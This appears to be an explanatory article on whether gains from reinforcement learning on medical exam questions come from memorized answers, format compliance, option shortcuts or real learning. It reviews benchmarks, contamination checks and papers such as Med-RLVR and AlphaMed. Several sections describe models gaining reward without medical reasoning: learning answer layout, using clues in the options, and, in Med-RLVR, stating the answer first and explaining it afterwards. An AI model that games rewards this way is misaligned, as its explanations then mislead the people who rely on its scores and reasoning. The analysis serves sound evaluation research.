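# Do medical reinforcement-learning gains come from memorized answers? Contamination and spurious rewards in training on exam questions

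## How medical exam questions are used to train and test language models

A large language model first learns by predicting text in an enormous body of writing, much of it collected from the web, in a stage called pretraining. Later stages shape how the model answers. In one of them, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring rule grades them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the grade comes from an automatic check against a known answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Most RLVR work has used mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. Answers to multiple-choice medical exams can also be checked automatically because every question comes with a key, and *MED-RLVR* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to train on them.

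Researchers also test models on exams of this kind. After RLVR on medical questions, a model tends to score higher on medical exams than its base model, the version before that training. The two scores alone are not enough to determine the cause. The model may have seen the test questions in pretraining and be recalling the answers. It may have become better at presenting what it could already work out, in which case a reward unrelated to medicine might have worked just as well. Or it may have learned some medicine from the answer key.

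### One question, one training step

Zhang and colleagues print an example from MedQA-USMLE, a collection of practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). A 23-year-old woman, 22 weeks pregnant, has had a day of burning when she urinates. She has no fever or tenderness over the kidneys. The task is to choose the best treatment from ampicillin (A), ceftriaxone (B), ciprofloxacin (C), doxycycline (D), nitrofurantoin (E) and "none of the above" (F). The answer marked correct is E. A doctor would reason that this looks like a bladder infection that has not reached the kidneys, and that pregnancy is a reason to avoid ciprofloxacin and doxycycline.

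At the start of a training step, the model answers the same question several times. Its responses differ because it picks each word partly at random. Each complete response is called a rollout. The example here uses eight rollouts per question; *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which trained a model on mathematics, sampled 64.

A short program then grades each rollout. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the response must contain reasoning and then an answer, each inside its own pair of tags. A response with the wrong layout gets −1, one with the right layout but the wrong letter gets 0, and one with the right layout and the correct letter, E, gets 1. Because the program checks nothing else, a rollout that reaches E through bad pharmacology or a guess also gets 1, which is a false-positive reward.

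Graders can't always find the chosen letter in a model's response. In early trials of *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, graders marked correct answers wrong because of their formatting. Smaller models and medically fine-tuned ones had the most trouble, but even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when prompted for a concise answer. *Medmarks* eventually accepted the letter, the text of the option, or both together. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) searches the response for two text patterns and picks an option at random if neither finds a letter. An exam score therefore depends partly on whether the grader can find the answer, and a model can gain points just by learning the expected format.

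The rewards now have to become a change in the model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, compares each rollout with the others for the same question. If the group has G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

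Suppose all eight rollouts have a valid layout and three of them choose E. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s, with a mean of 3/8 = 0.375 and a standard deviation of √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on the convention for the standard deviation. The sample formula, which divides by seven instead of eight, gives advantages of about +1.21 and −0.72.

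The update raises the probability of the words in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for words in the other rollouts. A clipping term limits the size of each update, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself. GRPO in this form assigns one advantage to the whole rollout, so the reasoning before the letter E gets the same advantage as the letter itself, regardless of how good the reasoning is.

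The size of the push depends on how the other rollouts did. The advantage for choosing E would have been +2.65 if only one of the eight rollouts had chosen it, and +0.38 each if seven had. If all eight had chosen E, or all eight had been wrong, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. The model learns nothing about the answer from such a group, and some training recipes discard these groups. The recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), for example, keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong rollout.

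Because medical exam questions have few possible answers, a model can be rewarded on questions it doesn't know how to answer. In mathematics a blind guess is almost never right, but eight blind guesses on a medical question include the correct letter about 77% of the time with six options and about 90% of the time with four.

The other is the layout rule. Imagine that all eight rollouts are wrong and four of them also break the layout. With Zhang and colleagues' rewards, GRPO would give the four tidy wrong answers an advantage of +1 and the four untidy ones −1. The model would learn something about tags and nothing about urinary infections. (Zhang and colleagues themselves used PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second model to estimate the baseline, where GRPO takes the group average.)

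### The main question sets

MedQA-USMLE is the English part of a question set that Jin, Pan and colleagues built from real and mock licensing exams and described in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020). They scraped the English questions from three question-bank sites (Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio), removed duplicates and randomly split the remaining 12,723 into 10,178 for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for testing. Almost all the questions describe a patient; in a sample of 100, only two tested a single fact. The common version has four options per question because the team deleted one wrong option from each. The pregnancy example comes from a version with more options.

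MedMCQA is much larger and its questions are much shorter, around 13 words on average. Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), in *MedMCQA*, gathered 193,155 questions from two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training, AIIMS PG and NEET PG, and from mock tests in books and on open websites. They used the mock tests for training, the NEET PG questions for development and the AIIMS PG questions for testing, and excluded from the last two sets any question that closely matched another. This guards against overlap between the parts of MedMCQA, but not against overlap with pretraining data. The answers to the test set are not public, so many evaluations report results on the development set, as Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, did with a sample of 1,000 questions.

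*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) tests how well a model reads research abstracts. Its questions come from articles whose titles are questions, such as whether statins before bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation. The model receives the abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. Two annotators labelled 1,000 questions by hand, and half of these form the test set. "Yes" is correct for 55% of the labelled questions, so a model that always answers yes scores far above the one-third expected from random guessing.

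The health part of MMLU-Pro has 818 questions and no training split. Researchers who train on MedQA often use it to test models on unfamiliar questions. MMLU-Pro was released in 2024, but its health questions all come from MMLU, an older and widely used benchmark. Wang and colleagues removed questions that more than four of eight small models got right, had experts check the rest, and used GPT-4-Turbo to expand the options from four to as many as ten. Memorizing that "the answer is C" would not help a model on the new version, but memorizing the text of the correct option still could.

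MedBullets consists of 308 questions in the style of the later USMLE exams (Steps 2 and 3), which Chen, Fang and colleagues collected for *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (2024). The Medbullets site had posted links to the questions on X between April 2022 and December 2023. MedQA also drew on that site, but it contains none of the 308. MedXpertQA, the newest of the six, contains specialist-level questions, 2,450 of them in text form according to *MedPAIR* (2025). It is also by far the hardest. The models that Warner and colleagues ran averaged about 24% on it, against 66% on MedMCQA and 78% on MedQA.

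| Set | Published | Source of the questions | Size and splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 2019 | Titles and abstracts of research articles | 1,000 expert-labelled (500 for cross-validation, 500 test); 61,200 unlabelled; 211,300 with machine-made labels |
| MedQA-USMLE | 2020 | US licensing exams, real and mock | 10,178 training; 1,272 development; 1,273 test |
| MedMCQA | 2022 | Indian entrance exams and mock tests | 182,822 training; 4,183 development; 6,150 test |
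| MMLU-Pro, health | 2024 | The older MMLU benchmark | 818, test only |
| MedBullets | 2024 | Board-preparation questions linked on X | 308, test only |
| MedXpertQA | 2025 | Specialist-level exam questions | 2,450 text questions |

The size of a test set limits how precisely it can measure a gain. For a score near 60%, the 95% margin of error from the choice of questions alone is about 2.7 points on MedQA's test set and about 5.5 points on MedBullets. Comparing two models on the same questions can give a smaller margin, but a three-point difference on MedBullets is still only nine questions.

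### How exam questions get into pretraining data

PubMedQA was released first, and MedQA followed a year later. However, the material in a dataset may have been public before the dataset was released. MedMCQA appeared in 2022 and includes exam questions going back to 1991. Jin, Pan and colleagues describe all of MedQA's source questions as freely accessible online, so the questions were on the web before MedQA existed.

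Developers who collect text at web scale also collect pages like these. Releasing a benchmark adds more copies, because people post the files on code and data-sharing sites and others repost them. Nananukul and Kejriwal describe the medical benchmarks as public and widely mirrored. To keep the questions out, a developer would have to find every copy, including the original question-bank page, which isn't labeled as test material.

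The conclusion that PubMedQA withholds from the test appears in the published abstract, so it ends up in the training data of anyone who trains a model on medical literature. The strongest baseline in the original PubMedQA paper was a version of BioBERT, a language model that had been trained on PubMed abstracts.

*Small Language Models Learn Enhanced Reasoning Skills from Medical Textbooks* (2024) argues that MedBullets questions were less likely than MedQA questions to have appeared in models' pretraining data because they were more recent. That was reasonable for the models of the time. But the last of the MedBullets questions went online in December 2023, so the argument fails for any model whose training data runs into 2024 or later.

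### Contamination, memorization, knowledge and elicitation

Readers often run these four together, and the pregnancy question is a convenient way to pull them apart.

Benchmark contamination is the presence of test questions, with or without their answers, in a model's training data. If the page with the question about the pregnant patient was in the pretraining text, the data was contaminated, even if the model retained nothing from that page.

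A model has memorized a training item if it can reproduce the item or its answer. For example, given the first half of a patient case, it might continue with the patient's exact temperature and pulse. Contamination makes memorization possible but does not prove it, because a model trains on a vast amount of text that it cannot later reproduce.

The exam is supposed to measure general medical knowledge. A model's training data may state in many places that nitrofurantoin is suitable for a bladder infection at this stage of pregnancy, and the model could then answer correctly for a patient who appears in no question bank. Jin, Pan and colleagues had two medical experts check 100 USMLE development questions against 18 standard textbooks, and the books contained enough evidence to answer 88% of them. So a high score does not by itself indicate that questions leaked.

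Elicitation means that reinforcement learning gets a model to use knowledge or skill it already had, rather than teaching it something new. Zhang and colleagues observed that their base model, from the Qwen family, could already reason about the questions but did not follow the required layout. Training that fixes the layout will raise the score without teaching the model any medicine. Training can elicit a memorized "E" as well as an understanding of antibiotics in pregnancy, so evidence that a gain was elicited does not show whether the model memorized the answers or understood the medicine.

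One way to investigate is to train with a spurious reward, which carries no valid information about correctness. For the pregnancy question, this could be a coin toss for each rollout, a format-only reward that gives 1 for any response in the required layout, or a deliberately incorrect reward that gives 1 for doxycycline. A spurious reward differs from a false-positive reward, where the answer key is correct and a rollout matches it by luck.

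Researchers use spurious rewards, such as rewards assigned by coin toss, as a control. They train the same base model on the same questions with the same settings, change only the reward, and compare the gains. If the coin toss raises the score as much as the correct answer key does, the information in the key cannot explain the gain. If only the correct key raises the score, the key mattered, but the model may not have improved at medical reasoning, because the key rewards a correct answer recalled from memory exactly as it rewards one the model worked out.

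## The reported gains and the explanations on offer

### Med-RLVR

Zhang and colleagues described Med-RLVR in February 2025. They started from Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter base model without instruction tuning, and trained it with PPO for ten passes through the MedQA training questions, using the rewards of 1, 0 and −1 described earlier. They compared this with supervised fine-tuning of the same base model on the same questions, in which the model learns to imitate the answer key. The two methods scored about the same on the MedQA test set. On the 818 health questions from MMLU-Pro, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored about 8 points higher.

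Those 8 points are the lead over the fine-tuned model, not the improvement over the base model. The lead is probably real, since two equally good models would rarely differ by more than about 5 points on 818 questions. Its cause is less clear, because the models differed in more than their training method. The fine-tuned model had learned to answer without reasoning, whereas the reinforcement-learning model wrote out its reasoning first. Zhang and colleagues think that fine-tuning probably taught the model shortcuts, and that reinforcement learning produced reasoning that carried over to unfamiliar questions.

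Their description of the training run gives some reason for doubt. They divide it into six stages:

1. The model writes brief answers and ignores the required tags.
2. It uses the tags but becomes wordy.
3. It keeps to the layout and reasons more concisely.
4. It announces the answer at the start of its reasoning ("The correct answer is C") and explains it afterwards. Its reasoning becomes much shorter.
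5. It reasons step by step before the opening tag, outside the place meant for reasoning.
6. It moves the reasoning back inside the tags and keeps it brief, though it still takes shortcuts of this kind on some questions.

The first three stages are mostly about layout. The fourth matters more for a claim about reasoning, because an explanation that follows the answer may have played no part in choosing it. Zhang and colleagues say nobody had observed this behaviour in mathematics or programming, and they suspect it comes from having the options in the prompt. When they penalized it, the model still gave the answer early in other ways. They saw similar patterns in the larger Qwen2.5-7B. They found none of the self-checking that other groups had reported in mathematics.

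Zhang and colleagues did not test for contamination. MedQA and the MMLU questions used in MMLU-Pro had been public for about four years when Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024. Zhang and colleagues call the MMLU-Pro questions out-of-distribution, which is fair for the reinforcement learning, since it used none of them, but Qwen2.5's pretraining data may have included them.

### AlphaMed

*Beyond Distillation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AlphaMed a few months later, using a different model family. Its base models are Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. The reward is 1 if the response ends with the correct letter inside a box (a typesetting command common in mathematics) and 0 otherwise. A correct answer outside the box scores 0, so the reward depends on both format and correctness.

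The training set has 19,178 questions, made up of the whole MedQA training split and a sample from MedMCQA's. Training used GRPO with eight rollouts per question. At 64 questions per step, the 300 steps are about one pass through the data. Liu, Wang and colleagues then tested the models on six sets, including the medical part of GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions. The gains and averages in this table are calculated from their unrounded scores.

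| Test | 8B before | 8B after | Gain | 70B before | 70B after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58.7 | 76.2 | +17.5 | 78.4 | 87.5 | +9.1 |
| MedMCQA | 56.2 | 64.5 | +8.3 | 72.5 | 75.1 | +2.6 |
| PubMedQA | 75.2 | 80.4 | +5.2 | 78.5 | 80.9 | +2.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, medical | 58.7 | 66.7 | +7.9 | 74.5 | 79.6 | +5.1 |
| GPQA, medical | 42.7 | 58.4 | +15.7 | 55.7 | 77.5 | +21.7 |
| MedXpertQA | 13.0 | 22.1 | +9.1 | 21.3 | 32.6 | +11.2 |
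| Average | 50.8 | 61.4 | +10.6 | 63.5 | 72.2 | +8.7 |

Two of the six tests, MedQA and MedMCQA, come from the same sources as the training questions. The paper's main text describes no check for test questions in Llama's pretraining data. But Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024 and MedXpertQA in January 2025, so the model cannot have seen the finished benchmark, although it may have seen older questions that the benchmark draws on. Gains of 9 and 11 points on MedXpertQA are hard to explain by recall alone.

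Liu, Wang and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that change one part of the training at a time, which are better evidence about causes than the headline scores. They had the 8B base model answer every training question five times and sorted the questions into six levels by the number of correct answers, from five to zero. For each source, they then took 200 questions from each level and trained a separate model on the resulting 1,200.

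The model trained on 1,200 MedQA questions averaged 59.0% over the six tests, up from the base model's 50.8%. That 8.2-point gain is more than three quarters of the gain from the full training set, with about 6% of the questions. Doubling the set to 2,400 added less than a point. It seems unlikely that 1,200 answer letters taught the model enough medicine to produce this gain, so most of the improvement probably came from abilities it already had.

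The PubMedQA result points the same way. A program generated these training questions from article abstracts and labelled them yes or no by looking for negations, so a model can learn little from them about treating patients. Training on 1,200 of them still raised the average to 55.7%, achieving almost half of the full gain. (PubMedQA is one of the six tests, but a five-point rise there would add less than one point to the average.) Liu, Wang and colleagues stress that this was the weakest of the three sources and left it out of the final training set, but the fact that it helped at all is more relevant to explaining where the gain comes from.

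Liu, Wang and colleagues also trained a model only on the easiest level, questions that the base model had answered correctly in all five attempts. On MedXpertQA, it beat HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model trained on reasoning from GPT-4o, which scored 16.8% against the base model's 13.0%. An answer key can add very little on questions that the model already gets right. They worry that scores obtained in this way "may not reflect genuine reasoning ability". But their MedXpertQA score kept rising as they added harder questions, as one would expect if the model learned something from the key. On MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, scores peaked at moderate difficulty and then declined.

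### Two systems from 2026

Later systems still train on MedQA, usually with more stages before the reinforcement learning. Liu, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling is Not All You Need*, trained Fleming-R1 in two sizes. They first trained the smaller model, which starts from Qwen2.5-7B, on about 103,000 worked examples with reasoning from a much larger model, then ran two stages of GRPO. The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA, a Chinese exam set called CMExam, and a generator that built new questions from Wikipedia.

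They report the score after each stage, which many papers do not. On MedQA, the 7B model went from 59.9% to 67.2% after the worked examples, then to 69.4% and 75.1% after the two rounds of reinforcement learning. About half of the 15.2-point gain came before reinforcement learning began, which the first and last scores alone would not show. The larger model starts from Qwen3-32B and skips the worked examples. Reinforcement learning took it from 87.0% to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct answers out of 1,273 questions.

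Fleming-R1 was both trained and tested on data from MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. The team filtered out malformed questions and reviewed the labels of any question that a strong model failed five times, but their description of the filtering does not mention comparing the training questions with the test questions.

In *InfiMed2*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models that read medical images as well as text. They built their 4B model from Qwen3.5-4B-Base, with further pretraining on medical material and supervised fine-tuning before RLVR. The RLVR set has 21,529 questions, including 2,000 text-only USMLE questions. Format counts for a tenth of the reward and accuracy for the rest. RLVR raised the model's average score on five image-based tests from 64.8% to 66.7%.

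This is the only one of the four projects that reports a step against contamination, and the step is partial. Its pipeline for scientific literature excludes the test questions of PMC-VQA, one of the five tests. But the team deliberately included exam-style material elsewhere, with medical exercises and selected image questions making up about a fifth of the last portion of further pretraining. Another of the five tests, OmniMedVQA, is also a source for RLVR, and the main text does not explain how the team kept its use in training separate from its use in testing.

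| System | Model at the start of RLVR | Tests that share a source with the training questions | Contamination check | Gain during RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-RLVR | Qwen2.5-3B | MedQA | None | About 8 points over fine-tuning on MMLU-Pro health; level with it on MedQA |
| AlphaMed 8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MedQA, MedMCQA | None described | 10.6 points, average of six tests |
| AlphaMed 70B | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | MedQA, MedMCQA | None described | 8.7 points, average of six tests |
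| Fleming-R1 7B | Qwen2.5-7B after worked examples | MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA | None described | 4.9 points, average of nine scores |
| Fleming-R1 32B | Qwen3-32B | MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA | None described | 2.5 points, average of nine scores |
| InfiMed2 4B | Qwen3.5-4B-Base after further pretraining and fine-tuning | OmniMedVQA, PMC-VQA | PMC-VQA test questions removed from the literature corpus | 1.9 points, average of five tests |

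The gains are smaller for models that were already strong or had already been trained to answer questions of this kind. The systems differ in so many ways that this is only a hint, but it is a reason to examine each model's starting score closely.

### What a fair baseline removes

Training can raise a model's score substantially just by making more of its answers readable, even if the model learns no medicine. For example, a base model might give readable answers to 70% of the questions and get 60% of those right. If unreadable answers count as wrong, it scores 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%. If training then makes 99% of its answers readable and their accuracy stays at 60%, the score rises by 17.4 points to 0.99 × 0.60 = 59.4%.

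The gain also depends on how the grader handles an answer it can't read. The MMLU-Pro grader picks one of its ten options at random. If a grader did the same with four options, the same two models would score 49.5% and about 59.7%, and the gain would shrink to about 10 points. With ten options, the gain would be 14.5 points.

A fair baseline removes this part of the gain by giving the base model the same help as the trained one: a clear instruction about the layout, a grader that recognizes any plainly stated answer, and enough room to finish. The best-known criticism of researchers for neglecting this concerns mathematics. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular reinforcement-learning papers with official or standardized scores for the same models. In most of the papers, the starting score was well below the standard one. In quite a few cases,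 even the score after training was lower than the base model's standard score.

A weakness of their method is that they took the standard scores from other publications and did not rerun the trained models under the better evaluation, which might have raised their scores too. So the essay shows that the size of many gains was unknown, but not that the gains were zero.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, avoids the problem by grading the same stored responses twice. One grader comes from public code. The other applies a single set of rules to both models and accepts an answer either in a box or in plain text. If the first grader finds a gain of $g_{\text{rep}}$ and the second a gain of $g_{\text{fix}}$, then the share of the reported gain that is due to format is

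$$\frac{g_{\text{rep}} - g_{\text{fix}}}{g_{\text{rep}}}$$

Lyu applied this to four pairs of 7B models, each a base model and a version trained on mathematics, and tested them on general multiple-choice questions, including MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public graders and 4.0 with the common grader, so 82% of the gain came from format. When language models graded a sample of the responses in place of the common grader, the figure was 77%. The base models had mostly stated their answers in a sentence, and several of the graders did not extract answers from sentences. On one set of 500 science questions, results for the same responses ranged from a gain of 30.6 points to a loss of 1.8, depending on which grader from public code was used.

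The finding doesn't extend to every model. In a 32B model trained with a different recipe, only about 2% of the gain came from formatting, because the base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked. The 7B result comes from one family of releases, and none of the training was medical. It does show that formatting can account for much of the measured gain on multiple-choice tests, and that anyone with the stored responses can measure this effect without training a model.

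Untuned base models are also harder to evaluate because they continue text plausibly, which may not mean answering the question. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of evaluating such models, describes one that continued a prompt with a wrong answer and then explained, like a teacher, why it was wrong. A grader that takes the first letter would count this as the model's own mistake. Med-RLVR started from such a model.

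AlphaMed's 8B model rose from 58.7% to 76.2% accuracy on MedQA, and part of that gain may come from answer format. For format to explain all of it, the grader would have to have been able to read only about 77% of the base model's answers (58.7 divided by 76.2), assuming that it could read all of them after training. The share of readable answers before training would therefore largely show how much of the gain a fair baseline would remove, but Liu, Wang and colleagues report only accuracy.

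Their results table shows that a prompt can raise a model's score without further training. Asking Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason step by step raised its score from 61.5% to 64.5% on MedQA and from 42.6% to 52.6% on the medical part of GPQA. The table has no step-by-step score for the Llama models that AlphaMed started from, so part of AlphaMed's gain may come from reasoning before answering, which a prompt might have achieved.

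The 8B base model's scores on MedQA are harder to explain. From their counts at each difficulty level, one can calculate that it answered about 41% of the training questions correctly, against 58.7% of the test questions. MedQA's questions were split at random, so the two figures should be close. The training answers had to be in a box, and the grader may have missed many of them. The two sets may also have had different numbers of answer options per question, or the model may have remembered the test questions better. On MedMCQA the figures are close, at about 54% for training and 56% for test.

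The main table in Fleming-R1's paper lists HuatuoGPT-O1-7B, a rival medical model, at 66.3% on MedQA, but the paper's analysis of reasoning errors counts 922 correct answers from the same model. If that analysis used all 1,273 test questions, the score was 72.4%. This six-point difference is as large as many of the gains that medical papers report.

Better prompts and graders leave the model itself unchanged. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) instead gave every model, including the base models, some practice at the test before comparing them. They used reinforcement learning on a single example, then training that rewarded a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. The gap between base and fine-tuned models on reasoning tasks then largely disappeared. This suggests that most of the effect didn't require a large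 set of correct answers. It doesn't mean that the original training was useless, because the base models were also trained before the comparison. Nobody has yet reported the same experiment on the medical systems above.

### Five explanations and what they predict

If a gain persists against a fair baseline, format no longer explains it well, but four other explanations remain. The model may be recalling test answers, using general knowledge that the training elicited, applying medicine it learned from the training questions and their answer key, or relying on shortcuts it learned from the answer options.

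An option shortcut is a clue in the answer choices that is unrelated to the patient. The correct option may be longer or more carefully worded than the others, or two options may contradict each other, so that one is likely to be right. RLVR rewards any habit that leads to the correct letter, including relying on such clues. The early answers in Med-RLVR would fit this explanation, though a model that knows the answer can also give it at once.

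Reading the reasoning helps only a little. Liu, Shu and colleagues used a language model to check responses with the correct final answer for major flaws, such as invented facts about the patient. It found them in 65 of Fleming-R1-7B's 943 correct answers on MedQA, or about 7%. They warn that the checking model makes mistakes, and a model that takes a shortcut can still write a plausible explanation afterwards.

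The table gives each explanation's prediction, assuming it is the only one at work. In practice, several may contribute to the same gain.

| Explanation | Old tests | Fresh tests | Other model families | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of test answers | Gain, only on questions whose answers the model has stored | No gain | Depends on what each family saw in pretraining | Gain possible if training of any kind brings out stored answers |
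| Elicited general knowledge | Gain | Similar gain | Gain where the base model fails to use what it knows | Gain possible |
| Format compliance | Gain that disappears with a tolerant grader | The same | Large where the base model ignores the layout, close to zero where it complies | Gain if training happens to push the model towards the layout |
| Option shortcuts | Gain that remains when the question is hidden | Gain where the options contain the same clues | Gain in most families | Little or no gain |
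| Learning from the training questions | Gain, largest on topics that the training covered | Gain on those topics | Gain in most families | No gain |

A fresh test is the best way to isolate recall, because recall is the only explanation that predicts no gain there. A gain on a fresh test could still come from any of the other four. If random rewards work as well as the correct answer key, that is evidence against both medical learning and shortcuts, because a model also needs the key to discover which shortcuts lead to correct answers. A gain that depends on the correct key could therefore come from medical learning or shortcuts.

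Testing other model families is the weakest of these checks for recall, because developers collect much of the same web text and two families can have seen the same question banks. A gain in both Qwen and Llama models would make a quirk of one family a less likely explanation, but both may have memorized MedQA.

Format-only rewards test more directly whether the gains come from format compliance. In mathematics, according to Lyu's survey of earlier work, rewarding a model just for giving a boxed answer recovered about half of the gain from rewarding correct answers.

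*How2Everything* (2026), which trains models to write practical instructions, tests the format explanation in another way. It applies the same reinforcement learning to copies of one model saved at different points in pretraining. The training added 3.6 points to the copy saved 10% of the way through pretraining and 20.3 points to the finished model. A model should learn layout about as easily early in pretraining as late, so this result counts against format as the main cause. The result cannot separate recall from general knowledge, because a model accumulates both during pretraining. Repeating the experiment with a medical model would be useful, but it requires a developer who has saved and released the earlier copies.

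AlphaMed's gains on MedXpertQA are evidence against recall as the whole explanation, and its gains from training on easy questions and on PubMedQA are evidence against learning from the answer key as the whole one. Two other explanations in the table, elicited knowledge and format, are consistent with both results. AlphaMed's published scores cannot distinguish between them because the reward required both a correct answer and the boxed format.

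### The most that memory can explain

Contamination can inflate a model's test score before training as well as after it, so a gain on a contaminated test need not come from contamination. If the base model already answers a question correctly from memory, training cannot raise its score on that question. Memory can explain a gain only on questions whose answers the model had stored but did not produce before training.

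This puts a ceiling on the part of a gain that can come from recall. Let *m* be the share of test questions whose answers the model stored during pretraining, and let *b* be the share of those questions that it answered correctly before RLVR. The stored questions contributed *mb* to the score before training. Afterwards they can contribute at most *m*, which happens if the model gets every one of them right. Therefore

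$$\text{gain from recall} \le m - mb = m(1-b)$$

Suppose a model has stored the answers to 30% of a test and already answered 80% of those questions correctly before reinforcement learning. Recall can then add at most 0.30 × 0.20 = 6 percentage points. If the reported gain is 15 points, at least 9 of them need another explanation.

One can also work backwards from a gain to the share of the test that the base model must have stored for recall to explain all of it. AlphaMed's 8B model gained 17.5 points on MedQA. If the base model did no better on stored questions than on the test as a whole (58.7%), it must have stored the answers to at least 42% of the test. One would expect it to do better on stored questions, which raises the required share. If it answered 80% of them correctly, the share would be 87%, but those questions alone would then have given it a starting score of about 70%, well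 above its actual score. Recall could therefore explain the whole gain only if the model had stored much of the test and was failing to use a good part of what it had stored. Liu, Wang and colleagues measured neither the share stored (*m*) nor the base model's accuracy on stored questions (*b*).

The contribution of recall may be far below the ceiling. After training, the model may still fail to produce some stored answers, and it may reach others by working through the case. But if the test for memorization misses stored answers, both the estimate of *m* and the ceiling will be too low. The formula also covers only answers stored in pretraining, and the model can learn others during RLVR if a training question is nearly identical to a test question.

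The starting score should come from a fair baseline here too. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 40% of a test and recalls every one, but the grader can read only 70% of its answers. With that grader, *b* is 0.7 and recall appears able to explain up to 12 points of the gain. With a grader that can read every answer, *b* is 1 and recall can explain none of it. The model recalled those answers both before and after training, so the 12 points came from format.

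Contamination can also make a gain look smaller. If a model already recalls the answers to half of a test, training that raises its accuracy on the other half from 50% to 60% will raise the overall score by only 5 points.

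## Checking whether test questions were in the pretraining data

The ceiling on recall, m(1 − b), is useful only with a rough estimate of *m*, the share of test questions whose answers the base model stored. Researchers can't measure *m* directly. If the training text is public, they can search it for the questions, which usually overstates *m* because a model can't reproduce most of what it trained on. They can also try to get the model to reproduce the questions, which usually understates *m*. If the training text is secret but the weights are open, they can look for statistical signs that the model was trained on a text, though these signs are the weakest evidence.

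### Searching an open corpus

The most direct check is a text search. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, searched Dolma 1.6, an open collection of pretraining text with 3.1 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). They split each MedQA and MedMCQA question into overlapping runs of eight tokens, called 8-grams, and looked for them in Dolma.

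| Part of the question set | Share found in Dolma |
|---|---|
| MedQA, training | 86.92% |
| MedQA, development | 98.10% |
| MedQA, test | 99.21% |
| MedMCQA, training | 22.41% |
| MedMCQA, development and test | 34.13% |

The MedQA figure may overstate contamination because it is based on matches of only eight words. The phrase "comes to the physician because of chest pain" is that long and could appear in many case descriptions. The paper's main text does not state how many 8-grams had to match before a question counted. If one was enough, almost any long question would count.

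Suppose every 8-gram has a 5% chance of appearing in Dolma by coincidence. A 13-word question, typical of MedMCQA, contains six 8-grams, so its chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. A 120-word patient case contains 113 8-grams, so its chance is 99.7%. These figures are fairly close to the published ones, even though no questions have leaked in this example.

Coincidence probably doesn't explain the whole result, though. Jin, Pan and colleagues split MedQA at random, so stock phrases should be equally common in the training and test questions. The gap between 87% and 99% is far too large to be due to chance. Reposted copies of the test file or a counting error could produce it.

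The published count covers only the questions, so a match doesn't show whether the answer was also in the data. A question-bank page may show the answer only after the reader chooses an option, so a web crawler may save the question without it. Someone may have posted the case of the pregnant patient on a forum to ask for help and been told the wrong antibiotic. To find out, a researcher would have to search for documents that contain both the question and the text of the correct option, then read a sample of the hits.

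Gallifant and colleagues tested OLMo-1.7-7B, a model trained only on Dolma, on 378 of the MedQA questions. It got 31.2% right, where guessing among four options gives 25%. If it guessed whenever it didn't remember, it recalled the answers to about 8% of the questions. The model could therefore recall very few answers, even though its training corpus overlapped with almost every test question. This result applies only to a small, early model under one prompt. A larger model would probably retain more, and *m* also includes answers that a model stored but failed to produce.

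### Swapping drug names

Gallifant and colleagues had selected those 378 questions for their main experiment, which swapped the drug names in exam questions. If a model recognizes a question by its wording, changing the wording without changing the medical content should lower its score. They used RxNorm, an American catalogue of drug names, to match generic names with brand names, and had physicians reduce the list to one brand for each generic. In the pregnancy question, for example, nitrofurantoin might become Macrobid. Two physicians then removed every question in which the swap created an error or ambiguity, leaving the 378 questions from MedQA and another 348 from MedMCQA.

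Accuracy fell by 4% on average, with drops ranging from 1% to 10%. Every open model with at least seven billion parameters did worse. Llama-3-70B, one of the stronger open models of the time, fell from 76.6% to 69.7%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of the drops are out of date, but researchers still use tests of this kind.

The larger models could match over 97% of the brand names to their generics when asked directly. Gallifant and colleagues infer that the models may have been relying on memorized questions. Another explanation is that brand names were rarer than generic names in the four open corpora the researchers searched. A model may know that Macrobid is nitrofurantoin and still reason less well about Macrobid because it has seen fewer sentences about when to prescribe it.

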